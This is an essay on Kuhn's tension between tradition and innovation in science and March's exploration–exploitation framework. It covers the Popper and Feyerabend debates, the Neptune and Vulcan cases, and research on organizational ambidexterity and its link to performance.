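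Kuhn answered that Einstein could tie these doubts to a specific technical puzzle about fluctuations in electromagnetic radiation. After 1925 Einstein was still dissatisfied with quantum theory but found no similar puzzle to work on. Kuhn thought the physicist David Bohm had the same problem. Kuhn shared Bohm's discontent with quantum theory, but expected an attack on its paradoxes to fail unless somebody could connect them to a concrete difficulty in current physics.

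### Outsiders

Several famous innovators came from outside the field they changed or had only just entered it. Kuhn himself wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that the people who invent new paradigms are almost always very young or new to the field. One of his examples was John Dalton, who was studying how water absorbs gases, a question in meteorology, when he worked out the atomic theory that transformed chemistry.

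Kuhn's argument allows for newcomers who overturn a theory they never spent years defending. Somebody must have done the detailed work that exposes the theory's problems, but a newcomer can be the one who uses it. Dalton's theory caught on because it made sense of results that chemists had been collecting and arguing over. Outsiders like Dalton have usually also had thorough training in another specialty, so they bring a tradition of their own.

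A counterexample to Kuhn's argument would be a scientist who overturned a mature theory without using the problems, instruments or results of the people who believed in it. None of Kuhn's critics in the London debate produced one. But famous cases are weak evidence for or against his argument, because people tend to forget the outsiders who failed and the far larger number of insiders who never changed anything. Finding out how often each kind of scientist succeeds requires data on many careers.

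### Popper's complaint

Karl Popper, who chaired the London debate, held that science advances when people propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. He admitted that normal science exists and that he had been only dimly aware of it before reading Kuhn, but he disliked it. He wrote that the normal scientist is "a person one ought to be sorry for", someone who has learned a technique without learning to ask why it works. Such scientists reminded him of the engineering students his friend Philipp Frank had complained about in the 1930s, who wanted only accepted facts that they could apply with a good conscience.

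Popper also doubted that this kind of work is normal. He argued that even descriptive botanists constantly run into real problems, such as why a plant grows where it does, and that these problems lead them to experiment and theory. In his view, physics had never had a single ruling theory of matter, because since antiquity those who thought matter was continuous had argued fruitfully with those who believed in atoms.

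Kuhn replied that a scientist can't break out of a framework without first working inside one. Popper had said that people can leave their frameworks at any time if they try, and Kuhn found this hard to reconcile with Popper's own view that scientists need frameworks. He added that philosophers and artists already follow Popper's advice by constantly criticizing their traditions and making fresh starts. Their fields have plenty of revolutions but don't progress as physics does. The same was true of chemistry and the study of electricity before the middle of the eighteenth century.

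This comparison has the same weakness as the optics case, because philosophers may argue more than physicists only because their questions are harder to settle. Kuhn gave a more interesting answer about matter, saying that until the twentieth century scientists mostly used theories of matter as tools rather than studying them. Early nineteenth-century chemists all used the rules for how elements combine by weight, but they disagreed widely about whether atoms existed. If so, productive work can require quite narrow agreement, since chemists needed to share methods and standards for a good result but not a view of what the world is made of.

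Kuhn and Popper still disagreed about strategy, though Kuhn thought the disagreement was small. Popper had granted that scientists need some dogmatism, since they will never discover how strong a theory is if they give in to criticism too easily. But he wanted them to keep searching for the theory's weak points, while Kuhn wanted most of them to keep working on their puzzles until something went badly wrong.

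### Feyerabend's case for many theories

Feyerabend accepted Kuhn's point about commitment and used it to argue for rival theories. He recommended two principles, tenacity and proliferation. Tenacity means sticking with a promising theory despite evidence against it, because the theory may develop until it can explain that evidence. Proliferation means developing alternatives even when the accepted theory seems to be doing well.

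Feyerabend argued that the second principle follows from the first. Scientists who have decided to keep a theory in spite of awkward facts can't then use such facts as their reason for dropping it. They need another theory that makes the difficulties look worse and promises to solve them. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics in its original form, but physicists couldn't use it against the law until they had the rival theory that heat is the motion of molecules. Kuhn himself had written that scientists don't reject a theory without an alternative, so Feyerabend asked why they should wait for a crisis before developing one.

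Feyerabend's main historical example was nineteenth-century physics, which had at least three incompatible approaches: mechanics, a theory of heat that made no use of mechanics, and the electromagnetic theory of Faraday and Maxwell. The conflicts between them led to relativity and quantum theory. Feyerabend concluded that science has a conservative component and a critical one at the same time, rather than alternating between periods of agreement and rivalry.

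Kuhn replied that scientists with a good theory can find problems more efficiently by using it than by inventing competitors, because their detailed work will show them where criticism is worthwhile. He argued that the rival approaches belonged to different specialties, each of which could carry on its own normal science. By then he thought a typical scientific community had perhaps a hundred members, sometimes far fewer.

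This last point is a large concession to Feyerabend. If each tradition belongs to a hundred people, science as a whole contains many traditions at any time, and their members can compete with and learn from one another, as Feyerabend wanted. Later historical work also supports Feyerabend. Nye reports that chemists went on using old methods and theories alongside new ones throughout the long period of Lavoisier's "revolution". In the twentieth century, Linus Pauling and Robert Mulliken developed very different accounts of chemical bonds, which turned out to complement each other. Kuhn's case for consensus is most convincing for small groups of specialists working on closely related problems.

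Feyerabend's objection applies less to the Utah essay than to the book. Lugg (1979), in *Kuhn and the Philosophy of Science*, pointed out that in 1959 Kuhn described tradition and innovation as pulling on scientists at the same time, and only later assigned them to separate periods. In a footnote to the essay, Kuhn added that, strictly speaking, the professional group rather than each scientist has to be both traditional and iconoclastic. Some members will be more traditional and others more iconoclastic, but their training and the nature of the work ensure that all of them feel both pulls to some extent.

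### No best ratio

Kuhn said that tradition and innovation are both essential, but he never gave a best ratio of the two, either for one scientist or for a field. When he said that most research is convergent, he was describing how scientists spend their time, not calculating how they should.

Kuhn came closest to the question in discussing what scientists do when a theory is in trouble. Watkins had complained that Kuhn's test for such trouble, whether the theory still adequately supports puzzle solving, was vague. Kuhn agreed, but thought the vagueness useful. Scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth, but they apply them differently, so some will give up on a theory long before others do. This disagreement spreads the group's risk. Most announcements that a theory has failed turn out to be wrong, and if everybody believed them, nobody would be left to show how the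 old theory could cope. But there would be no new theories unless some scientists believed them.

In a footnote, Kuhn considered deliberately dividing the profession by calculating the probability that each theory is right and assigning a corresponding fraction of scientists to it, but he treated the idea as absurd. In his account, how many scientists defend the old theory and how many look for a new one depends on their personalities, education and previous work. He explained why some disagreement is better than none, but gave no reason to think that these accidents produce the right amount.

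### Teams and mixed disciplines

*Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024), a chapter in a collection edited by the philosopher K. Brad Wray, argues that Kuhn relied on assumptions that held for individuals working within isolated disciplines, so his conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for today's more collaborative and interdisciplinary science. How far his conclusion holds may depend on how scientists organize their teams.

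Teamwork by itself seems a fairly mild problem for Kuhn's argument, because he had already said that the group has to combine both attitudes. One team member can trust the standard method while another keeps looking for alternatives, so neither has to manage the tension between the two attitudes alone.

Mixing disciplines is a more serious problem, because Kuhn's argument depends on someone knowing a theory well enough to see that a result threatens it. Suppose physicists and ecologists build a climate model together, and the forests in it grow too slowly. The ecologists may think this threatens a basic assumption about how plants respond to heat, while the physicists may think it is a detail to adjust. Each group has learned from its own textbooks which discrepancies it can safely ignore, and neither can easily check the other's judgement.

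## Where the parallel between firms and science holds and where it fails

March and Kuhn both described groups that teach newcomers a shared set of beliefs and then depend on someone to notice when those beliefs are wrong. Several researchers have since used March's words for Kuhn's tension between tradition and innovation. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, write that the choice between productive tradition and risky innovation "mirrors" other well-known pairs, including exploitation and exploration. *Explore with caution* (2019), which maps how physicists' interests change, describes Kuhn's tension as a conflict between exploring promising new areas and building on past work. Wang, Yan and Cui (2023), in *Unpacking the Essential Tension of Knowledge Recombination*, call it a "tradeoff".

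These studies examine what scientists choose to work on, whereas Kuhn was mainly concerned with scientists' commitment to a theory. If a chemist uses standard methods to make a compound that nobody has made before, Foster and colleagues would put the resulting paper in their riskiest category because it introduces a new chemical. Kuhn would call the work normal science because the chemist relies on accepted theory. A physicist who changes specialties may likewise explore a great deal without doubting any theory in either field.

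Wilden and colleagues cautioned that anyone who extends March's terms to a new domain should define that domain clearly. For science, this means saying whether a piece of work is considered new relative to the scientist's earlier topics, the field's published results, or the field's accepted theory.

### The two accounts part by part

| March on organizations | Kuhn on science | Similarity | Main difference |
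|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Normal science | People use methods they trust | Normal science produces knowledge that nobody had before |
| Exploration | Search for a new paradigm | Results are uncertain and may take years | Kuhn expected this mainly when a paradigm is in trouble |
| Organizational code | Paradigm | Newcomers learn it, and it guides their later work | The code can change one belief at a time |
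| Socialization | Scientific training | Newcomers come to agree with the group | Training also teaches people to spot results that don't fit |
| Turnover | Arrival of young scientists and outsiders | New people may see things differently | In science, they have usually had long training in some tradition |
| Turbulence | Accumulating anomalies | Trusted beliefs stop working well | Anomalies come from research, while the laws of nature stay the same |

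Exploitation and normal science match less well than they seem to. March listed "discovery" under exploration, but normal scientists discover things all the time. They measure quantities nobody has measured and apply theories to cases nobody has worked out. If every new finding counted as exploration, nearly all research would too, and the word would no longer distinguish the two attitudes Kuhn had in mind.

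The organizational code also changes differently from a paradigm. In March's simulation, the organization can correct one belief without changing the others. Kuhn described the move to a new paradigm as rebuilding the field from new fundamentals, which also changes many of its methods and applications. The code's updates are therefore more like the routine corrections of normal science than like a revolution.

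Kuhn argued that scientists don't drop a paradigm until they have a replacement, because without one they would no longer be doing research. A company, by contrast, can close an unprofitable product line before it has a new one.

The most important difference concerns training. In March's simulation, when a member learns the organization's code, the only effect on the organization is that it loses one source of disagreement. The member doesn't get any better at noticing where the code is wrong. Kuhn's main claim was that training does improve this ability. Because the simulation leaves this out, March's finding that slow socialization preserves useful disagreement is not evidence against strict scientific training, though the benefit Kuhn claimed would have to outweigh the loss of disagreement.

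### A changing world and a growing list of problems

In March's model of a turbulent environment, the facts change over time, so an organization that does nothing becomes steadily more wrong. The facts that physics and chemistry study stay the same. A theory that was right a century ago is still right, and a year without research would leave the field with as many false beliefs as before.

The list of unsolved problems does change, mostly through the scientists' own work. In Kuhn's example, eighteenth-century chemists had long known of puzzling changes in weight during reactions, but treated them as a nuisance until new techniques for handling gases made the problem look much more serious. Outside demand, which is closer to a change in a company's market, can also make an old problem urgent. Errors in astronomy before Copernicus mattered partly because people needed accurate predictions for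 calendars and astrology.

March's strongest case for a steady supply of newcomers came from simulation runs in which reality kept changing. Runs with a stable reality are a better guide for a science with stable laws, and in those runs Rodan found that very little turnover was best. Economics and virology are closer to the changing case, because economies and viruses change while people study them.

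### Managers, budgets and sales

A company's management can decide to move a tenth of the budget from improving products to looking for new ones. Nobody can do this for chemistry. Funding agencies, universities and journals all influence what chemists work on, but each controls only part of the money or recognition, and they don't have to agree.

A laboratory is more like a firm than a scientific field is, because it has a director and a budget. A field is more like an industry. Advice to managers may be useful to the director of a laboratory, but a field has nobody in a position to follow it. Less research is also available at the level of fields, because work that builds on March has mostly dealt with firms, according to Wilden and colleagues.

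A firm can also do well on a false belief. A company can make money from a useless tonic that its managers sincerely think works, as long as customers keep buying it. March's simulation leaves this possibility out because it scores an organization by how many facts it gets right, so in this respect the simulation suits science better than business.

In Kuhn's account, scientists judge a paradigm by how well it helps them solve puzzles, rather than strictly by whether it is true. Ptolemy's paradigm helped astronomers solve puzzles even though its picture of the heavens was wrong. Still, a theory has to keep agreeing with measurements, and scientists can't change a planet's motion the way a firm can change its customers' preferences by advertising.

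### Rivals for time, or one the source of the other

March wrote that exploration and exploitation "compete for scarce resources". Kuhn thought that detailed work within a tradition leads to the discoveries that overturn it. Both claims can be true, because March was writing about how people spend their time now and Kuhn about what they will be able to find later.

Suppose a group has ten years. It spends the first t years on detailed work within its theory and finds one useful anomaly in each. It spends the rest looking for a new theory. If its chance of success in each of those later years is proportional to the number of anomalies it has collected, its expected number of successes is proportional to

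t(10 − t).

Suppose a group has ten years and waits t years before looking for a new theory, and that the anomalies it finds while waiting help the search. The expected number of successes is then proportional to t(10 − t), which is 0 if the group starts immediately, 16 if it waits two years, 25 if it waits five and 0 if it never starts. If anomalies made no difference, the expected number would be proportional to 10 − t, and the group should start at once. In both versions, a year spent working within the old theory is a year not spent looking for a new one. The best waiting time of five years comes entirely from the assumption that anomalies arrive steadily and all help equally, and Kuhn gave no such figure.

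March describes a dependence in the opposite direction, since organizations need exploration to supply the ideas they later refine. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) found this order in individual careers, where runs of high-impact work tended to begin as people moved from varied topics or styles to a narrower set. Their finding is compatible with Kuhn's, because a career may include a period of searching, then years of focused work, and then a problem that prompts another search.

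March's and Kuhn's views of experience can also both be right, since a scientist may become better at finding a theory's faults with experience but less willing to abandon it. If so, the person who finds an anomaly will often not be the one who uses it, as Kuhn's examples of newcomers suggest.

It is less clear how far the dependence Kuhn describes applies to firms. An engineer who has run a chemical plant for twenty years will probably be among the first to notice that a reaction isn't behaving as it should. But a fall in sales doesn't point to a particular mistaken belief the way a failed prediction can. Customers may have left because of the price, the product or a competitor's advertising.

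### One scale or two

Gupta, Smith and Shalley (2006), in *The interplay between exploration and exploitation*, asked whether exploration and exploitation are opposite ends of one scale or "orthogonal", meaning that they can vary independently. They concluded that the two usually exclude each other within a single person or unit, but can vary independently across loosely connected ones.

For one person's hours, a single scale is hard to avoid. Someone who works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them exploring has 30 left. Liu and colleagues built this into their measure of how widely a person's work is spread, which is

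H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n,

where pᵢ is the share of the person's works on topic i and n is the number of works. A scientist who writes four papers on the same topic scores 0, which counts as pure exploitation. Two papers on each of two topics give 0.5, and four papers on four topics give 1, which counts as pure exploration. The measure is reasonable for a person's attention, but nobody could use it to discover that exploration and exploitation are independent, because any increase in one is by definition a decrease in the other.

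For groups, whether exploration and exploitation appear to trade off depends on how the researcher measures them. Suppose laboratory A has 400 staff hours a week and spends 100 on exploring and 300 on exploiting. Laboratory B is three times the size and spends 300 on exploring and 900 on exploiting. Laboratory C is the same size as A but spends 200 on each. C explores more than A and exploits less, but B does more of both. A researcher who surveys many laboratories of different sizes could therefore find a positive relationship, even though an hour spent on one activity can't be spent on the other. If the researcher used shares of time instead of hours, the trade-off would be perfect, because the two shares always add up to 100%.

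The connection is looser still across a whole field, because groups can use each other's results without using them up. One laboratory may need another's careful measurements to test a new theory, and the laboratory that made them loses nothing by publishing them. Groups may still compete for grants.

In *Balance Within and Across Domains*, Lavie, Kang and Rosenkopf (2011) offered a way to reconcile the two views. They argued that a firm faces trade-offs and conflicting routines if it tries to balance exploration and exploitation within one domain, meaning a discrete field of activity. It can avoid some of these problems by exploring in one domain while exploiting in another, for example by working with an unfamiliar partner on a familiar product. They thought studies had found only limited support for March's balance hypothesis because those studies had looked for balance within a single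 domain.

Their approach also helps with science, where one project can combine a familiar theory with an unknown object.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. They could either change the theory or assume that something unseen was pulling on the planet. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) reports that Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel considered the first option in the 1820s and suggested that gravity might act differently on different bodies. Experiments counted against the idea, and he had given it up by the 1840s.

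Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead independently worked out the mass and position of a new planet that would account for the discrepancy. Astronomers observed Neptune on 23 September 1846, close to where the two had predicted. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) describes a change to Newton's law as a last resort for Le Verrier.

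Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, and it was moving slightly faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) recounts that the discrepancies were too large for Le Verrier to blame on the experienced astronomers who had made the observations. In 1859 he found that adding 38 arcseconds per century to the perihelion's motion made the theory fit almost perfectly. The later figure is 43 arcseconds per century, or one degree in about 8,400 years.

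Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and it became known as Vulcan. A doctor named Lescarbault soon reported seeing a planet cross the face of the Sun. Le Verrier closely examined Lescarbault's instruments and presented the observation to the French Academy of Sciences in January 1860.

Le Verrier admitted that the object was too light to have the required effect, but he kept believing in Vulcan. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) confirms that a planet with 1/17 of Mercury's mass couldn't explain the anomaly on any realistic orbit. Other reports were sporadic, and astronomers didn't see Vulcan when they predicted it would appear. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of supposed sightings of such bodies between 1761 and 1865. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's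 motion without an extra planet.

Vulcan wasn't an absurd idea. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) calculates that a planet of about three Earth masses, circling the Sun about every three days, would have produced the right effect. Astronomers have since found many such planets around other stars.

### Could anyone have labelled the projects beforehand?

In his work on both Neptune and Vulcan, Le Verrier kept Newton's law and used it to look for a planet, so both projects were normal science. In March's terms, he exploited a theory while exploring the solar system. He could have described both projects this way at the time, and the later failure to find Vulcan didn't make the description of his 1859 work wrong.

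He couldn't have known whether the method suited the problem. A prediction about an orbit follows from the law of gravity together with other assumptions, such as the number of planets. If the prediction fails, the failure alone doesn't show which of these to change. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called the central laws of a theory its "hard core" and the adjustable assumptions around them its "protective belt". Proposing Neptune and Vulcan changed the protective belt. Lahav and Massimi concluded that cosmologists facing the same kind of choice today, between dark energy and a new theory of gravity, will learn the answer only in hindsight.

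In 1859 Le Verrier had good reason to trust Newton's law of gravity. For sixty years after Newton's calculation, astronomers had predicted only half of the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point where it comes closest to the Earth. Some proposed changing the law, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. Pierre-Simon Laplace later explained irregularities in the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, and the discovery of Neptune explained those in the orbit of Uranus. In all three cases, astronomers who kept the law had been right. A success trap would look the same from inside, since people in one repeat a method because it has worked, and in 1859 keeping the law was both the sensible decision and a trap.

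Scientists following Kuhn's own guidance wouldn't have picked out Mercury either. He thought there was probably no fully general answer to which anomalies deserve close attention, but he listed some features that make them pressing. An anomaly may clearly challenge a fundamental part of the paradigm, get in the way of important practical work, become more serious as techniques improve, or resist solution for a long time. Mercury's extra motion was tiny and had no practical importance. It challenged a fundamental law only if no undiscovered planet was causing it, and nobody knew whether one was.

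A long search without a result isn't a reliable sign that a project will fail either. When some physicists considered giving up conservation laws to explain beta decay, a form of radioactivity, Wolfgang Pauli instead proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino. Enrico Fermi used it in his 1934 theory of beta decay, but physicists had no direct evidence for it until 1956. For more than twenty years, the neutrino was as unobserved as Vulcan. One difference was that the neutrino helped Fermi's theory explain beta decay, whereas predictions of Vulcan's appearances kept failing. Lakatos called a programme "degenerating" if its new predictions turn out false. He thought this kind of record should count, but it builds up only after a project has begun.

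Changing the theory was no safer than looking for a planet:

| | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Newton's law and add a planet | Neptune: astronomers found it in 1846 | Vulcan: nobody found it |
| Change the law of gravity | Bessel's proposal: experiments went against it | Small changes to Newton's law: no lasting solution. General relativity: success in 1915 |

In the 1890s, Asaph Hall and Simon Newcomb tried to explain Mercury's motion by altering the inverse-square law. If gravity weakened as distance to the power 2 + δ instead of 2, the perihelion would advance by about πδ radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so an advance of 43 arcseconds a century requires a δ of about 0.00000016. Someone who had urged astronomers in 1890 to stop defending the old theory and explore would have been right that Newton's law needed replacing, but might still have backed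 the wrong replacement.

The anomaly in Mercury's orbit only partially supports Kuhn's dependence argument. The Planet Nine paper states that the anomaly "paved the way" to new physics. But Kuhn wrote that nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of Mercury, and that general relativity came out of a crisis that Mercury did not help create. On his account, normal science had produced an exact number that a new theory could explain, but it hadn't led anyone to look for that theory.

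### Which lessons carry over

March's argument about feedback applies to science most easily. It requires only that people do more of what has recently worked and that familiar work shows results sooner than unfamiliar work. Scientists and laboratory directors can behave this way without a market or a chief executive. The hot stove effect, in which people drop a good option after early bad luck, can also occur without either.

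Competency traps may be even stronger in science. A factory that adopts a new method still produces the same airframe, even if the first few cost more. Kuhn noted that an old and a new paradigm never solve exactly the same problems, so scientists who switch may lose some solutions they already had, in addition to starting with less practice.

March's case for slow socialization applies to disagreements that a community can settle one at a time, such as which of two instruments is more reliable. It is weaker for disagreements about a whole theory. Mercury's 43 arcseconds are the difference between what astronomers observed and what Newton's theory predicted, so nobody could have found them without learning to calculate with the theory. A field that kept newcomers away from the accepted theory might preserve more disagreement, but fewer people would be able to say exactly where the theory fails.

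A ratio of exploration to exploitation that works for a firm can't simply be copied to a science, even if someone could measure it. The figure would depend on whether the researcher counts hours or discoveries, whether exploration includes any new topic or only a new theory, and whether the unit is a person or a field. For example, an observatory director in 1860 who wanted to spend a tenth of the budget on exploration would first have had to decide whether to include the search for the hypothetical planet Vulcan.

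## Ambidexterity: how organizations try to do both

In research on organizations, ambidexterity is the capacity to explore and exploit, either at once or by turns. A company can aim for it by giving exploration to a separate unit (structural ambidexterity), letting employees divide their own time between the two (contextual ambidexterity), or having everyone explore for a while and then exploit (sequential ambidexterity). In *Organizational Ambidexterity*, Hill traces the structural form to articles that Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly published in 1996 and 2004, and the contextual form to a 2004 article by Cristina Gibson and Julian Birkinshaw.

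### Separate units under one leadership

If a new venture sits inside an established business, managers will compare its results with those of products that already sell, and it will usually lose out on funding. A separate unit can hire different people and work at its own pace, but it may lose access to the parent company's cash, customers and expertise, which are its main advantages over a start-up. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) therefore recommended separate units whose leaders belong to a closely integrated senior team.

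*USA Today* at first separated its online news service from the newspaper without integrating the two. The newspaper lost more than half a billion dollars in its first decade and made its first profit in 1992. It became the most widely read daily in the United States, but young people were reading fewer newspapers and newsprint was getting more expensive. In 1995 its president, Tom Curley, asked Lorraine Cichowski to start the online service. She was free to run it as she chose, and she hired outsiders and put them on a different floor from the newspaper.

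By the end of the decade the website was making a small profit but growing slowly. The newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and shared little with it. Most of the available capital went to print, and the online unit began to lose talented staff. Cichowski wanted to make the unit a separate company. Curley chose closer ties instead, and in 1999 he adopted a plan to share news among the newspaper, the website and the 21 local television stations of the parent company, Gannett.

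In 2000 Curley replaced Cichowski with an executive who supported the plan and hired an outsider to set up a television operation. The three units kept their own staff, offices and ways of working, but their heads now met daily to go over stories, and print reporters got video cameras and broadcast training. Executives' bonuses now depended on growth across all three media rather than in their own unit. He also dismissed several senior executives who didn't share his commitment to the plan. When the internet bubble burst and other papers' profits plunged, *USA Today* made $60 million, partly from its website.

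The units were separate before and after 2000, so separation alone can't explain the improvement. Closer integration may explain it, but the website also had a new leader by then, and the newspaper was still attracting national advertisers.

Separation has drawbacks even where it works. In 1991 Glenn Bradley, the president of the contact-lens maker Ciba Vision, cancelled dozens of small research projects on conventional lenses to pay for six projects that were more radical. Annual sales rose from about $300 million to over $1 billion in ten years. But each new unit had its own research, finance and marketing staff, and the people selling conventional lenses had to earn the money to pay for them. Gibson and Birkinshaw (2002), in *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity*, listed drawbacks of separation including duplicated effort, poor coordination, and low morale in units that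 management runs mainly for cash.

O'Reilly and Tushman also compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries:

| How the company organized the project | Projects | Share that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Team drawn from several departments | 9 | None |
| Independent team without senior support | 4 | None |
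| Separate unit with integrated senior leadership | 15 | More than 90% |

These differences are too large to be luck, even with so few projects. They could still partly reflect reverse causation, because senior executives have more reason to take an interest in a project that is going well. The changes over time are more informative. Eight projects moved to the separate-but-integrated design and seven improved substantially, while two of the three that moved away from it got substantially worse. But companies tend to reorganize troubled projects, and some of those would have recovered anyway. Projects inside the existing departments did just as well when the innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly.

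### Letting employees divide their own time

Gibson and Birkinshaw preferred to have the same people do both. Suppose a salesperson can work on an existing account to meet a quota or spend time on a new customer with slightly different needs. In a contextually ambidextrous company, managers leave this choice to the salesperson and try to create conditions in which people choose well. Following earlier work by Sumantra Ghoshal and Christopher Bartlett, Gibson and Birkinshaw named four such conditions: discipline, ambitious goals ("stretch"), support and trust. Pushing only discipline and stretch burns people out, while too much support and trust produces a "country club" where nobody gets any work done.

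One unit of an American oil and gas company kept tight central control of its broad goals, capital spending and risk assessment, but otherwise gave its people considerable freedom. Under such an arrangement, whoever notices a change can respond to it without first persuading another department. However, people are less sure what their job is. Gibson and Birkinshaw also acknowledged that current business typically drives out other work, as one would expect from March's argument about feedback.

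They surveyed 4,234 people in 41 business units of ten multinational companies. The survey covered "alignment", whether management systems worked coherently toward the organization's goals, and "adaptability", whether those systems allowed quick responses to change and encouraged people to challenge outdated practices. These are only rough measures of exploitation and exploration, since a company can react quickly to a competitor without searching for anything new.

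They sorted the units into four groups and compared how senior staff rated the units' performance on a seven-point scale. Senior staff also rated alignment and adaptability in the first analysis, while more junior staff rated them in the second.

| Group | Units in the first analysis | Performance, senior staff rate everything | Performance, junior staff rate alignment and adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
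| High on both | 5 | 4.60 | 4.13 |
| Average on both | 18 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| More adaptable than aligned | 11 | 3.74 | 3.88 |
| More aligned than adaptable | 7 | 3.21 | 3.41 |

Using different raters cut the gap between the top and bottom groups by about half, and units high on both had almost no advantage over units average on both. A manager who is pleased with a unit will probably rate everything about it favourably, which would explain much of the original result.

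The 41 units are also less independent than they look. Three of the five top units belonged to one French automotive engineering company, and a single company also dominated the bottom group. To check whether that company's dominance of the bottom group affected the ranking, Gibson and Birkinshaw added other units to the group, and the ranking stayed the same. They also found a correlation of 0.75 between the performance ratings and financial results relative to competitors, but they could check this only for the ten firms as a whole, not for individual units.

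The published version, *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* (2004), reports that ambidexterity accounted for the link between the four conditions and performance. A survey taken at one time is weak evidence that the conditions led to ambidexterity and then to better performance, since a unit that is already doing well can more easily be supportive and trusting.

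### Taking turns

A company that alternates between exploration and exploitation doesn't need to run two cultures side by side. It can fund many uncertain projects while exploring, then concentrate on the best of them while exploiting. But every change of phase takes time, because people need new goals and often new skills.

Suppose the company loses half a year each time it switches between exploring and exploiting. It then loses 25% of its time with two-year phases and 10% with five-year phases. Longer phases waste less time but make the company slower to respond. If the market shifts at a random point in an exploiting phase, the company waits half a phase on average before it next explores, which is one year with two-year phases and two and a half years with five-year phases.

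The company also has to recognize when to switch. The success trap makes this difficult because good results give managers no reason to end an exploiting phase. By the time results are bad, the company may have little money to explore, and the people who are good at exploring may have left.

General Electric helped to popularize Six Sigma, a programme that uses statistical measurement to reduce errors to about three per million. Jeffrey Immelt, a later chief executive, wanted more growth from new technology. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he invested $100 million in the company's New York research centre and tied part of executives' bonuses to goals that included generating ideas. Mary Benner, a management professor at Wharton, said in the same publication that companies don't achieve a balance by swinging between enthusiasm for efficiency and enthusiasm for innovation. Her claim may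 be too strong for industries that change slowly, where a company might have time for long phases of each.

### How efficiency programmes crowd out exploration

When the same people explore and exploit, methods designed for one can spread to the other. Benner and Tushman studied this in *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), using twenty years of data from the photography and paint industries. Photography was moving from chemical film to digital technology, while paint makers were mostly trying to cut costs and use less solvent.

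They measured process management, the systematic improvement of routines, by counting each firm's ISO 9000 certifications. To get one, a company documents its procedures and an outside body confirms that it follows them. They measured exploration by checking how much each patent issued between 1980 and 1999 built on knowledge the firm had used in earlier patents.

In both industries, firms with more process management produced more patents that built on what they already knew, and such patents made up a larger share of the total. In photography, the number of patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm also fell significantly, so the larger share did not come only from adding routine patents. Even moderately exploratory patents, which drew up to nearly 40% on familiar knowledge, gave way to patents that drew 80% or more on it. The effect was weaker in paint.

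Benner and Tushman argued that process management reduces variation in how people work and affects which innovations a firm selects. An improvement to an existing photographic film is easier to measure than the benefits of a product that doesn't exist yet. Benner also warned against applying these methods to innovation itself. A company that tries to improve its patenting process may count patents and end up with more patents that are each less important.

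The firms chose whether to seek certification, so the study doesn't establish that certification caused the change. A photographic film manufacturer that had already decided to get the most out of its old business might have sought more certificates and cut exploratory research at the same time. Patents also don't capture exploration that firms leave unpatented. A follow-up study, *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, examined new products during the same shift to digital photography and again found that more process management was associated with a weaker response to the new technology. Because it didn't rely on patents, the concern about unpatented exploration is less serious, though firms still chose their own level of process management.

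Benner advised companies to keep using efficiency programmes where they make sense but to exclude them from areas devoted to innovation. This is an argument for separate units, or at least separate rules.

### Does doing both improve performance?

In the best-known early test, *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, He and Wong (2004) studied 206 manufacturing firms. Sales grew faster in firms that pursued both exploratory and exploitative innovation, and more slowly in firms where one far outweighed the other.

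These are two different findings. Suppose a survey scores exploration and exploitation from 1 to 5. We could multiply the two scores to measure how much an organization does both, and subtract one from the other to measure imbalance.

| Firm | Exploration | Exploitation | Product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Firm C is as well balanced as A but does far less of everything. If A grows faster than C, it might be because A has more money or better managers. The product mixes up balance with the total amount of innovation. A large laboratory can likewise do more exploration and more exploitation than a small one without being better balanced. Sales growth is also an imperfect test, because the returns to exploration may arrive after the researchers have stopped measuring.

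*Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Junni and colleagues, found that the relationship between ambidexterity and performance depended heavily on circumstances and research methods. It was stronger outside manufacturing. It was also stronger in studies that combined exploration and exploitation into one measure, relied on people's perceptions of performance, or collected their data at a single time. Any of these three methods could inflate the result, which is a reason to doubt the studies that found a stronger relationship.

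Kerry and DeSimone (2019), in *Learning organizational ambidexterity*, report that the meta-analysis's corrected overall correlation between ambidexterity and performance is only 0.06. If both measures are normally distributed, a firm with above-average ambidexterity would have about a 52% chance of above-average performance, compared with 48% for firms below average in ambidexterity. Ambidexterity could still have a useful effect in some industries, despite the small average. Kerry and DeSimone also argue that existing estimates are confounded or biased because the usual models leave out how exploration and exploitation affect each other.

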